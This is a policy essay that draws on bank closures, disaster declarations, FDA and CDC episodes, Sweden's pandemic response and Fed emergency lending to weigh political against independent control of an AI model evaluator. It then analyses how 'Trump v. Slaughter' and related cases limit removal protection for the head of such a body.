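The case for independence applies better to testing than to final decisions. Before release, an evaluator can write down what it thinks a model can do and how well the safeguards will hold, and outsiders can later compare those predictions with what hackers and other laboratories managed to do. That comparison may be possible within weeks for cyberattacks, as it was with Fable, but for biological weapons it may come far too late or never. A legislature could insulate the findings first, where it can check whether insulation is working, and be more careful about delegating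 the final decision.

Rules that barred a specific act, such as lending above a limit, did more for price stability than rules about the governor's job. This suggests that legal effort on AI should also go toward rules about specific acts. The nearest equivalents are a ban on releasing certain models before the evaluator has reported and a duty to publish by a set date. Either would apply even if the director were unwilling to resist the executive.

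Posen's argument is less encouraging. Central banks had a rich, organised industry that wanted them to succeed at their main task. AI developers may value a skilled government tester, but they also want to sell their models soon. Posen expected banks to support a central bank less when it also regulated them. If the same is true of AI, an evaluator will lose some industry support when it gets the power to stop a release. Insurers, or the banks and hospitals that AI-assisted attacks would harm, might replace that support, though they have less at stake in any single model.

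The FAA's experience is directly relevant to the deal that ended the Fable controls, in which Anthropic promised the government staff and computing power. CAISI has little money and probably needs the help. But testers who depend on a company's engineers to explain its model are in much the same position as the FAA's specialists before the crashes, so the company, as well as a hostile White House, could keep a bad result out of the report. An evaluator with enough money to hire its own engineers and run its own tests would be harder for either to mislead.

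## How have political and independent bodies decided in emergencies?

In an emergency, officials have less time, weaker evidence and more people pressing them than in an ordinary year. Bank failures and natural disasters happen often enough for researchers to count what officials did. In both, elections seem to affect decisions that are supposed to depend on a bank's solvency or a disaster area's need, though researchers disagree about how much. The Covid pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis offer fewer decisions to count, but outsiders know more about who pushed for what.

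### Failing banks and the election calendar

A bank that has lost its capital can stay open for years by using new deposits to pay off old ones. The government has to close it or take it over, and delay usually raises the final cost. Officials deciding whether to withdraw a dangerous AI model are similarly tempted to wait.

A 2005 study by Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging-market countries from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks. Using a hazard model, which estimates a bank's chance of failing at a given moment if it has survived until then, the study found that governments were much less likely to act shortly before an election than shortly after one. The banks that governments took over had been losing an average of 1.9% of their assets a year. In *Too Many to Fail*, a later paper using the same data,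 Brown and Dinç infer that many of these banks had lost money for several years before the government stepped in, so officials had some choice about the date. All the failures happened in 12 of the countries, so a small number of elections could drive the result.

The later paper also found that governments were less likely to take over or close a bank when the country's other banks were weak. The rate of takeovers and closures rose by 15 to 40% as those other banks went from fairly weak to fairly healthy. Holding back may have been prudent, since closing one bank in a panic can start a run on the rest. The election effect is harder to justify, because the date of an election does not indicate whether a bank is solvent.

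Liu and Ngo (2014), in *Elections, political competition and bank failure*, found a similar pattern in the United States, where corruption and weak institutions seem less likely to explain it than in emerging markets. They used the dates of governors' elections, which differ between states, and estimated that a bank was about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election. The drop was more than twice as large where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the state legislature.

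Their raw counts are weaker evidence. Between 1976 and 2012, 850 banks failed in the year before a governor's election and 783 in the year after. The expected pattern appears only outside the savings-and-loan crisis and the 2007–2010 financial crisis, with 145 failures before elections and 206 after. Most states elect governors in the same midterm years, so one bad year such as 2010 can dominate the count. The statistical model is meant to account for this, but the evidence for a delay during a real crisis therefore depends heavily on the model.

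A governor has no authority over the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the federal body that deals with failed banks, but politicians can still influence it through other people. When the FDIC tried to seize AmTrust, a Cleveland savings bank, in January 2009, a local congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop it. AmTrust stayed open for another 11 months and lost $667 million of its capital in that time. Its failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion.

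Germany's savings banks allow a more direct comparison between politicians close to a bank and a body further removed from it. Local governments own these banks, and the mayor or county administrator usually chairs the board. When a bank gets into trouble, that official can rescue it with taxpayers' money or leave it to the regional savings bank association, which imposes a restructuring plan and may merge it into another bank. *The Political Economy of Bank Bailouts* (Bian, Haselmann and colleagues, 2016) examines 148 cases between 1994 and 2010. Local politicians were about 30% less likely to put in public money in the year before an election than in the year after. The association's decisions did not depend on its board members' party or on whether the local politician sat on the board. The banks it rescued went on to perform better and had more capital.

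Germany got these results even though politicians also sat on the association's board. The association's members were deciding about someone else's bank, and its other banks had to pay for the rescue. For the same reasons, an AI body might do reasonably well with politicians on its board if they had no stake in a particular developer.

Elections can also make governments act sooner. *Elections, Special Interests, and Financial Crisis* (Keefer, 2007) found that governments facing competitive elections intervened faster in insolvent banks than other governments and gave those banks less money, with a difference of 10 to 20% of GDP. A ruler who doesn't have to worry about voters can keep protecting a banker friend indefinitely. Competitive elections may therefore reduce favours to bankers overall, but also tempt politicians to delay bad news in the year before a vote.

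### Which storms count as disasters

An American president can declare a disaster, which releases federal aid, without asking Congress or giving a reason. Reeves, in *Political Disaster*, counted 914 declarations across the 50 states from 1981 to 2004 and compared them with insurers' records of the damage. He measured a state's competitiveness by the loser's average share of the vote in the previous three presidential elections. With damage and other conditions held equal, he estimated that a highly competitive state received 0.87 declarations a year after 1988, compared with 0.43 for an uncompetitive one. He found no such effect before 1989.

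Congress passed the Stafford Act in November 1988, which gave presidents more money to distribute and more discretion over when to distribute it. That is a plausible reason for the change, but Ronald Reagan left office two months later, and Reeves could not rule out that Reagan's successors behaved differently. The result also depends somewhat on the definition of a competitive state. Measures based only on the most recent election, including experts' lists of battleground states, generally showed no significant effect.

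*The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments* (Garrett and Sobel, 2002) found that, from 1991 to 1999, states important to the president's re-election received more disaster declarations. It also found that states received about $31 million extra for each member they had on a House committee overseeing FEMA, the federal disaster agency. The paper estimated that 44.5% of relief money followed these committee seats, and this estimate is the source of the common claim that politics explains half of American disaster relief. Because the figure measures Congress's influence over an agency, it is a poor argument for moving control from the president to Congress. After FEMA joined the Department of Homeland Security, the committee effect disappeared, but states important to the president still received more declarations, according to *The Political Economy of FEMA*.

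Other researchers doubt that presidents favor states for political reasons at all when they grant disaster relief. Richard Sylves and Zoltán Búzás studied decisions from 1953 to 2003 and found that a state's partisanship made no significant difference to whether the president approved its request, although Reeves pointed out that their study had no objective measure of damage. Williamson's (2017) doctoral dissertation concluded that presidents do not consider electoral value when they provide relief. Governors may also account for part of the pattern. *Governors as Opportunists* (Gasper and Reeves, 2010) argues that governors of electorally important states exploit that importance when they ask for declarations.

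*Disastrous Discretion* (2022) may reconcile some of these results. It studied hurricanes, whose paths are close to random, and found political bias only after storms of medium strength, when areas governed by the president's party got up to twice as many disaster declarations. Presidents helped everyone after catastrophic storms, and light storms clearly didn't warrant aid. The bias accounted for 10% of relief spending, or $450 million a year. In Harvard Magazine's *The Politics of Disaster*, Reeves had similarly called actual need the best predictor of a declaration and said that politics had an effect in marginal cases.

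Most decisions about AI models are likely to resemble decisions about medium-strength storms, where the right response is ambiguous. Almost any president would stop a model that testers showed could design a working pathogen. The decision is harder when a model helps attackers somewhat more than competing models do, as in the dispute over Fable in June 2026, because a leader could plausibly defend either choice. A statute that specified in advance which test results trigger which actions would leave fewer ambiguous cases, whoever made the decision.

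### The drug regulator in 2020

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise an unapproved drug in an emergency if it is reasonable to believe that the drug may work and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency sits inside the health department, and the president can dismiss its commissioner at will. In 2020, an election year, the White House pressed the FDA over three Covid treatments or vaccines, and the agency yielded, or appeared to yield, on two.

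In March 2020, President Trump began praising hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. The best-known evidence for it was a non-randomised French study of 36 patients. On 28 March the FDA authorised the drug for hospital patients who could not join a trial. Rick Bright ran the federal office that had formally requested the authorisation. He later said in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had wanted far wider access and that he lost his job for resisting. In June, Britain's large RECOVERY trial reported that the drug did not help. In the published results, 27% of patients who took it died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who did not. The FDA withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, 11 weeks after granting it.

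Doctors in several other countries also used hydroxychloroquine that spring, without Trump's involvement. The standard for an emergency authorisation is deliberately low, so the FDA might have authorised the drug without pressure. Britain handled the uncertainty better by enrolling thousands of patients in a trial.

The pressure was more obvious with convalescent plasma, which is blood plasma from people who had recovered. Senior government scientists, including Anthony Fauci, had reportedly urged the FDA to wait for better data. On 22 August Trump accused the "deep state" at the agency of delaying treatments until after the election. The FDA authorised plasma on 23 August, the day before the Republican convention. It relied mainly on data from a programme that had treated more than 70,000 patients without a control group. Stephen Hahn, the commissioner, said when announcing the decision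 that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 Covid patients. He had confused a relative reduction in deaths with an absolute one, and he apologised the following day.

RECOVERY later found no benefit from plasma for hospital patients in general. Another trial, published in 2022, found that outpatients who received it early were about half as likely to be hospitalized. The treatment therefore had some value, but mostly for patients the FDA did not have in mind. In August the agency lost a chance to learn this sooner, and it lost some of its reputation just before it had to judge the vaccines.

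In autumn 2020 the FDA wanted Covid-19 vaccine makers to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose before seeking authorisation. The rule made a vaccine before the 3 November election practically impossible. The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks, and Trump said the standard sounded like a political move. On 6 October the FDA published the two-month standard in briefing papers for its outside vaccine advisers. The White House cleared the formal guidance the same day.

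Removal protection played no part in this, because Hahn had none. The FDA had already told the companies what it expected, and guidance from the White House could not undo that. The companies also had a commercial reason to comply, because polls showed that fewer Americans were willing to take a vaccine they suspected of being rushed. For that reason, nine vaccine makers had promised in September not to apply before they had good evidence from large trials. Peter Marks, the career official in charge of vaccines, had told Reuters that he would resign if the FDA approved an unsafe or ineffective vaccine. To overrule the FDA, Trump would have had to publicly dismiss people a month before an election and then find a company willing to apply.

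An AI evaluator can get only some of the same support. A drug company needs customers to trust its regulator, and an AI developer selling to a bank or a hospital may need that too. But a developer can usually sell a model without any government's approval, so it has less reason to defend the testers. An evaluator could more easily copy the advisory committee's papers, which gave the FDA a regular way to publish that did not depend on the White House's review of guidance. CAISI had no such channel when officials told it to stop publishing.

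Waiting also did harm. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, applied for authorisation 11 days later, when it had enough safety data, and received it on 11 December, nine days after Britain's regulator had authorised the vaccine. By January about 3,000 Americans were dying of Covid each day. Doses were scarce at first, so starting earlier would have saved some of these people, but only a fraction. The White House chief of staff reportedly told Hahn on the last day to authorise the vaccine by evening or resign, though Hahn disputed this. The advisers had voted 17 to 4 in favour by then, and if the threat had any effect, it probably sped up the authorisation by a few hours.

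Political direction worked much better for vaccine supply. In May 2020 the Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to manufacture doses before anybody knew whether they worked. A drug regulator could not have done that, and a cautious budget official might well have refused. The administration spent billions of dollars to save months, but relied on the trials to determine whether the vaccines worked.

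### When the experts were wrong

The most damaging American mistake at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic was technical. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test for the virus and sent it to state laboratories in early February 2020, but many could not get one component to work. Later reviews blamed contamination at the CDC, and the agency's own review also found a design flaw. Hospitals and universities could have used tests they had built themselves, but after the government declared an emergency, the Food and Drug Administration required them to get authorisation first. It relaxed that rule only on 29 February, whereas South Korea had approved a commercial test on 4 February.

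No public account traces the faulty kits or the authorisation rule to an order from Trump, though he was playing down the virus in those weeks, and a more worried president might have asked sooner why so few Americans were getting tested. Two expert agencies each followed its normal standard of quality, and together they kept the country from detecting the epidemic. Neither was responsible for the combined result. A minister or president is supposed to notice that kind of gap, but nobody did for most of a month.

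Sweden left more decisions to its experts during the COVID-19 pandemic than almost any other democracy. Its constitution forbids ministers to tell an agency how to decide an individual case, and by custom governments intervene even less than the constitution allows. The cabinet could have given the Public Health Agency general instructions in 2020, but it mostly followed the advice of the agency and its chief epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. Sweden kept schools open for children under 16 and restaurants open with restrictions, and it relied heavily on voluntary distancing.

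By the end of 2020, Covid had killed Swedes at roughly ten times the Norwegian rate and four times the Danish one. Sweden compares better over a longer period and against more countries. The World Health Organization estimated that in 2020 and 2021 Sweden had about 56 excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without a pandemic) per 100,000 people a year, compared with 32 in Denmark and 109 in Britain. Swedish children also missed much less school than most. How one judges these results depends on whether Sweden is similar enough to its neighbours for a fair comparison, and on how much one values school and ordinary liberty, a question on which epidemiologists have no special authority.

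In its final report of February 2022, Sweden's official Covid-19 inquiry judged that relying mainly on voluntary measures had been broadly right, but that the country should have acted earlier and more forcefully in the first weeks. It also criticised the government for depending too much on one agency's judgement. The agency had been slow to accept new evidence on some questions. For example, it did not recommend masks on public transport until January 2021, and then only at rush hour. Outside scientists had been objecting for months, but no procedure obliged the agency to answer them. An AI evaluator with the final word could likewise keep using a flawed test unless the law gave a second body the right to challenge its method.

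Cross-country research does not settle whether independent health agencies did better. There is no widely used index of their legal independence like the one Cukierman and colleagues built for central banks. A related study of 177 countries, published in the *Lancet* in 2022, found that standard ratings of pandemic preparedness did not predict infection rates. The United States had scored first on one of those ratings in 2019. The study also found fewer infections in countries whose people trusted their government and one another. Trust may have made people more willing to comply with any sensible policy, whoever chose it, though high-trust countries differ from others in many ways.

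### The CDC dismissals of 2025

An advisory committee helped the FDA in 2020, but such a committee can protect an agency only while its members keep their seats. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. He said they had conflicts of interest and that replacing them all would restore public confidence. Within days he chose new members, several of them critics of vaccines or of the government's Covid policy.

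On 27 August the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she approve the new committee's recommendations in advance and dismiss career scientists without cause. Kennedy denied asking for blanket approval. The White House said she was not aligned with the president's agenda. Several of the CDC's most senior scientists resigned in protest. The Senate had confirmed Monarez under a new law that required its consent for the post, but this did not prevent her dismissal.

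Kennedy had a democratic argument, since Trump had campaigned with him and promised him wide influence over health, and a new government may reasonably want different advisers. But the committee's seats were well worth controlling because its votes had legal effects that advice usually lacks. Federal law tied insurance coverage and free vaccines for poorer children to its recommendations. If a legislature attached an automatic consequence to an AI evaluator's finding, such as a pause on release, it would make the evaluator's staff a more valuable target in the same way, and it would need to protect them better than Congress protected these advisers.

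In December the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for all babies. It will take years to measure the effect on disease. The main measles outbreak of 2025 began in January, months before the dismissals, so that year's case count, the highest in more than 30 years, is not evidence of their effect. In polls by the health research group KFF, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in September 2025, though some of that drop came before the dismissals in June. States including California and New York also began to issue or coordinate their own vaccine recommendations, so the expert advice Americans got depended more on where they lived.

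### Emergency lending with two signatures

Emergency lending by the Federal Reserve is a working example of shared control. Since the 1930s the Fed has had the power to lend outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Until 2010 the law left this decision to the Fed's board, which normally needed five votes. In March 2008 the board used the power to prevent the collapse of Bear Stearns, an investment bank, and the Fed eventually lent about $29 billion against the firm's worst assets. Only four governors were available to vote, so the board had to rely on an exception that allowed fewer votes in an emergency. An AI commission would probably need the same exception.

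Six months later the Fed let another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, fail, and the next day it agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, said that Lehman had lacked the collateral for a legal loan. The economist Laurence Ball examined the records for a 2018 book and concluded that Lehman probably did have enough collateral, and that Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, had in effect made the decision, though the law gave him no role in it. Paulson had told colleagues that he did not want to become known as "Mr. Bailout". Officials who were there reject Ball's account. If he is right, a political appointee directed an independent body during the crisis without leaving a signed record.

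The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Treasury secretary to approve any Fed emergency lending programme in advance. It also barred loans designed to save a single company and required the Fed to report to Congress within seven days. Some economists worried that needing the secretary's approval would slow the Fed down or give politicians control of it. Speed has not been a problem so far. In March 2020 the Fed and the Treasury announced several programmes within a week, and in March 2023 they agreed on a new one over the weekend after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

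The political worry was better founded. On 19 November 2020, after Trump had lost the election, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend several of the pandemic programmes beyond the end of the year. The Fed replied publicly that it would have preferred to keep them all. Mnuchin said that Congress had meant them to end then and that markets had recovered. Democrats accused him of taking tools away from Joe Biden. Markets stayed calm, so the decision did little visible damage, and the public could see who had made it and that the Fed disagreed. By contrast, ten years after Lehman collapsed, people were still arguing about who had decided not to rescue it.

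Where overriding an expert body is possible but difficult, the body's decision stands until a leader sets it aside. Under Dodd-Frank, a programme can't start until the secretary agrees, so he can stop it by doing nothing, which takes little effort and is easy to hide if the proposal never becomes public. Similarly, if every restriction on an AI model already on sale required a minister's approval, the minister could protect a developer by not signing. An evaluator could instead restrict a model for a few days on its own authority and need the minister's signature only for a longer restriction. The model would then at least be restricted at the start of any delay, though a false alarm would occasionally waste a week.

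### The errors each side tends to make

Political control most reliably distorts the timing of decisions and the outcome of borderline cases. Politicians put off closing a bank until after an election, or declare a disaster after a medium-sized storm in a politically friendly state. In the plasma case, they wanted good news before a convention. Leaders can do all this without lying about a catastrophe, and the statistics suggest that they mostly respond properly to catastrophes. Experts are more likely to keep to a standard or theory that suited calmer times, and to neglect harms outside their own field. The CDC's test and Sweden's advice on masks both fit this pattern.

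Experts can also be too quick to act. In 1976 the CDC's director urged a vaccination campaign against a swine flu that had appeared at an army base in New Jersey, and President Gerald Ford, who was running for election, accepted the advice. About 45 million people got the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because of a rare paralysing illness, and the pandemic never came. It is hard to say whether the error was expert or political, because Ford's advisers favoured the campaign and he also had an interest in looking decisive.

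Almost none of the famous cases is a clean test of one kind of control. The FDA was an expert agency under political pressure, and Sweden's cabinet chose to defer to its experts. Writers also choose cases because something went memorably wrong. People remember the *Challenger* launch because the shuttle was lost, but when a manager overrules worried engineers and nothing goes wrong, there is no inquiry. Cases in which a minister quietly corrected a bad expert decision are just as hard to find. There is no complete list of emergency decisions in which a leader pressured an expert body, so nobody can say how often the leader was right.

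The studies of banks and storms avoid this problem because they count ordinary decisions along with notorious ones. But they cover politicians' failures far better than experts' failures, because researchers can look up when an election was held but have no comparable date on which to expect an expert to be stubborn. The studies also concern decisions that officials have made hundreds of times, such as rescuing banks and paying for storm damage. In 2026 officials had restricted a frontier model only once or twice, and they had no past cases to show them what a normal decision looked like.

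## Can US law still protect the head of an AI safety body from removal?

Removal protection was Congress's standard way of helping agency heads resist the kind of pressure put on the FDA's commissioner in 2020 and the CDC's director in 2025. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices held that this protection is unconstitutional for the leaders of a commission that exercises executive power. CAISI's director never had removal protection, so the ruling did not change his legal position. It does limit the protection Congress could give the head of a future AI body, and how much depends mainly on that body's powers.

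### From a Portland postmaster to the housing regulator

The Constitution describes how presidents appoint senior officials, but the only way it mentions to remove them is impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court considered whether Woodrow Wilson could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. The Court held the law invalid. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that a president can't carry out the laws alone, so he must be able to remove the people who do it for him.

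Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court unanimously accepted a limit on that power. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in a one-line letter that gave no cause. The justices decided that the commission was not really executive because it investigated and reported for Congress, advised courts on remedies, and otherwise used powers they called "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Congress later created many more commissions on the same pattern.

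*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) extended protection from removal to an independent counsel who investigated crimes by senior officials. Seven justices concluded that this protection would not interfere too much with the president's constitutional duties. The counsel was an "inferior officer", an official supervised by a more senior one. The exception for inferior officers may still help protect an AI evaluator.

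After that the Court turned towards presidential control. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) it rejected a double layer of protection, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could remove members of an accounting board only for cause and the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. In *Seila Law* (2020) it rejected protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but kept exceptions for multi-member expert commissions and for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same rule to the head of a housing finance regulator with narrower powers, because the justices didn't want to rank agencies by importance. Congress therefore couldn't preserve protection for the single head of an AI regulator by limiting the regulator's powers.

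### What the Court decided in *Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he accused them of none of these. Slaughter sued and won in the trial court, which considered itself bound by *Humphrey's Executor*, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision.

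Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one person so that voters know whom to blame. Anyone who uses that power on the president's behalf must answer to him, and Roberts thought this meant the president must be able to remove them at will. He relied heavily on the House of Representatives' 1789 debate on creating the first departments. Members deleted words that seemed to grant the president power to remove a secretary and substituted words that assumed he already had it.

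Roberts then noted that the FTC now writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in-house, and sues companies in federal court, all under about 80 statutes. He called these powers executive and said it was not a close case. In his view, later decisions had left standing only the observation in *Humphrey's Executor* that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" can fall outside the rule. The majority overruled anything else that remained of the decision.

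He also doubted that independence produces neutral expertise. He wrote that agencies free of the president tend to fall under the influence of Congress, and supported this by quoting *Presidential Administration* by Elena Kagan, who joined the dissent.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that dissent, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She thought the debate of 1789 had settled only that the president could remove officials, not whether Congress could set limits. Roberts replied that if removal is part of the president's own power, Congress can no more restrict it than it can restrict pardons. Sotomayor also pointed to more than a dozen presidents who had accepted independent commissions, and to other constitutional values, such as impartiality and continuity. She argued that presidents had still kept plenty of influence over the FTC by naming its chair and shaping its budget.

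Whoever is right about 1789, her argument that the other safeguards depend on removal protection should worry anyone designing an AI commission. Without that protection, a president can fire every member from one party, even if the law requires members from both, and can end a seven-year term after one year. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two commissioners left, both Republicans.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but warned about its consequences. Congress may have given commissions broad powers because it expected presidents not to control them. Presidents now control them, and Congress would probably need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto and take the powers back.

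When the Supreme Court finds a removal protection unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that clause and leaves the rest of the statute in force. This could happen to a new AI law. Suppose Congress gave a commission the power to license every frontier model and protected its members from removal. After a successful challenge, the commission would still license models, but the president could fire its members at will. Congress could add a clause ending the licensing power if the protection is struck down, but then a lawsuit from a single developer might leave the country with no regulator for frontier models.

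### An office that only tests and reports

Courts would probably uphold for-cause removal protection for the director of an AI testing office who serves a ten-year term, if the office tests models that developers provide voluntarily and sends its findings to Congress. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies to help with its own functions, though it may not force them on the president. He also cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Court treated investigating and informing as work that can merely assist legislators.

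The Supreme Court did not say exactly where executive power begins, though. Justice Sotomayor's dissent lists the Chemical Safety Board among the endangered agencies, even though the Board's main job is to investigate accidents and publish its findings. A dissenting justice has some reason to make a ruling sound as broad as possible, and the Board is an imperfect example of an adviser to Congress because it belongs to the executive branch and can require companies to report accidents. Still, its inclusion suggests that an AI testing office should be outside the executive departments to have a good chance in court.

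The office's legal position would change as Congress gave it more to do. No court has ruled on such an office, so these are predictions based on the reasoning in *Slaughter* and the earlier cases.

| Addition to the testing office | Would the director's protection survive? |
|---|---|
| It can demand a model by subpoena, which Congress or a court has to enforce | Probably, because congressional committees investigate in much the same way |
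| It can fine a developer that refuses | Probably not, because punishing a company for breaking a law is executive |
| The law makes every developer wait 30 days before release while the office tests | Probably, if the director can't shorten or extend the wait |
| It also runs tests for the White House and the Commerce Department | Doubtful, because the director begins to look like the president's subordinate |
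| A finding of danger automatically blocks the release | Probably not, because the finding then decides what the law requires of a company |

The last row follows from *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A budget law required the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, to estimate the federal deficit and report what spending cuts were needed, and it required the president to order exactly those cuts. The Court held that the Comptroller General was executing the law, even though his formal task was only to write a report, because he interpreted the law and his conclusions bound the president. An AI evaluator whose findings automatically stopped a release would be in a similar position.

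A statute that ties test results to automatic actions would limit favouritism, but the chief tester would probably lose protection from removal. A legislature that wants to keep that protection has to let someone else decide what to do about the results.

### A licensing body and a body that can order a halt

A commission that licenses frontier models would almost certainly lose removal protection, because it would write safety rules, apply them to individual companies and punish violations, much as the FTC does in its field. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does the same for reactors and is also on Sotomayor's list.

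Congress could try letting officials who serve at the president's pleasure issue licences, while a tribunal whose members are protected from removal hears appeals. Roberts left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. But he also counted the FTC's in-house judging as executive, so it is unclear whether Congress could protect an expert AI tribunal. Even if it could, the tribunal might help only developers who were refused licences. No developer would appeal if a president pressed officials to approve its dangerous model, so the law would have to let somebody else challenge approvals.

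Removal protection is the least likely of the three to survive if the official can order a developer to stop a release or a training run. The official would need penalties or lawsuits to make a private company obey, and *Buckley* treated the decision to sue lawbreakers as the president's. If the halt were a response to a cyberattack or a foreign theft of model weights, the government could also invoke the president's own powers over defence and foreign affairs. Sotomayor accepted that courts could step in if Congress stopped a president from carrying out his constitutional role in such areas. This director's protection might therefore have faced a serious challenge even before *Slaughter*.

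Under the Supreme Court's current reading of the Constitution, Congress has the most room to protect officials from removal when their only power is to report. Their work is also the easiest for outsiders to check.

### The Federal Reserve exception

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day as *Slaughter*, a different Supreme Court majority kept Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in her job. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over claims that she made false statements on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the Fed. No president had tried to fire a governor before. Cook's term runs until 2038, and the law allows removal only "for cause".

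Five justices let the governor stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Roberts wrote that the president should first have explained the evidence to her and given her a way to respond by a deadline. He rejected the government's argument that a president alone decides what counts as cause, so courts can review the reason. It has to be substantial, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Without that requirement, a president could use any misstep as a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in both cases.

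Lawyers disagreed about how much *Cook* settled. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reported that the Court had held the governors' protection constitutional. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) treated the constitutional question as unresolved. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* said only that the ruling "reinforces the possibility" of greater protection.

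The opinion partly supports each side. The Court's official summary states that the governors' protection is consistent with the Constitution, and adds that the justices did not want to create doubt about the Fed's status. But they were deciding whether to suspend a lower court's order, and they ruled on the narrow ground that Cook hadn't received a proper chance to respond. The government had also conceded, for purposes of that dispute, that the statute was constitutional. The research service's reading seems closer to what the majority wrote, although a later Court could more easily revise an interim ruling than a final judgment. Trump could also give Cook notice, hear her answer and try again to remove her, and the courts would then have to decide whether the mortgage claims are a good enough reason.

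Supporters of an independent AI regulator might claim the same exception, since political pressure seems to do similar damage in both fields. Alexander Hamilton worried that a national bank would lose its credit if people merely suspected the government of manipulating it. Buyers and foreign governments might likewise stop trusting an American safety test if they thought the White House could change the result.

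But the Court based the exception for the Fed mainly on history, and AI oversight has no comparable history. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 under directors who answered to private shareholders, and a second bank followed in 1816. The Fed also sets its own budget, and commercial banks own its 12 regional banks, whose representatives help set interest rates. CAISI has nothing similar. Congress could copy the Fed's structure by creating an AI body with its own revenue and regional laboratories owned by the industry, but OpenAI and Google would then own part of the body that tests them.

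Kagan had questioned the Fed exception a year earlier, when the Court endorsed it in an order about two other agencies. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) quoted her view that the Fed's independence rests on the same constitutional foundations as those agencies' independence. In *Slaughter*, the dissenters asked how closely a new body must resemble the early banks, and the majority didn't answer. A future Court with different members might extend the exception by analogy to an AI safety body, but legislators would take a large risk by relying on that now.

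### Putting the evaluator under Congress

Congress could instead put the testers in the legislative branch. The obvious model is the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president can't dismiss its head, the Comptroller General, who serves a single 15-year term. Congress can remove the Comptroller General only by impeachment or, for causes listed in the law, by a joint resolution that the president signs or Congress passes over a veto.

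Under *Bowsher*, Congress may not give executive power to an official whom it can remove, so a GAO for AI could test, report and testify but couldn't license a model or order a halt. It also couldn't count on the cooperation CAISI has built with developers, some of which prefer to work with officials who can help with classified threats. Congress could back it with subpoenas, but a developer might fight one in court until its model was out of date.

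An evaluator under Congress would also be subject to political control by Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science from 1972 until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it. A guaranteed term does little to protect a director's independence if the committee that receives the director's reports can abolish the office in the next budget.

Placing an office in the legislative branch does not always stop a president from removing its head either. In May 2025 Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, who led the Copyright Office in the Library of Congress. Her office had just published a draft report on whether developers may train AI on copyrighted work. The report may not have been the reason, since Trump had fired the Librarian of Congress two days before he dismissed her. That September, two of three appeals judges let Perlmutter return to work during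 her lawsuit, partly because her job included advising Congress. The third judge thought her office exercised executive power. In January 2026 the Supreme Court chose to decide *Slaughter* and *Cook* before ruling on the government's request to keep her out of the job.

The judges could disagree about Perlmutter's office because it both advises Congress and administers copyright registration. An AI office with a similar mix of duties would be open to the same dispute.

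Private bodies are another option. Roberts noted that Congress has chartered organisations that exercise no governmental power, such as the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University. A chartered non-profit laboratory could choose its own director and decide what to publish about the models it tested. But the accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund* was also private in form, and the Court treated it as part of the government because it regulated an industry. To avoid the same treatment, a chartered laboratory would have to operate without regulatory power.

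### Protecting people below the top

*Slaughter* concerned commissioners who lead an agency. Jones Day (2026) pointed out that the case did not directly address inferior officers or ordinary civil servants, but thought it gave the government new arguments against protecting them from removal too.

Congress could protect the evaluator's director from removal by making the director an inferior officer. The Commerce secretary would appoint the director and could remove the director only for cause, while the president could still dismiss the secretary at will. The Supreme Court allowed this kind of protection in 1886, and in *Seila Law* it kept the protection for officers with limited duties who don't make policy. A director who only tests models fits that description fairly well.

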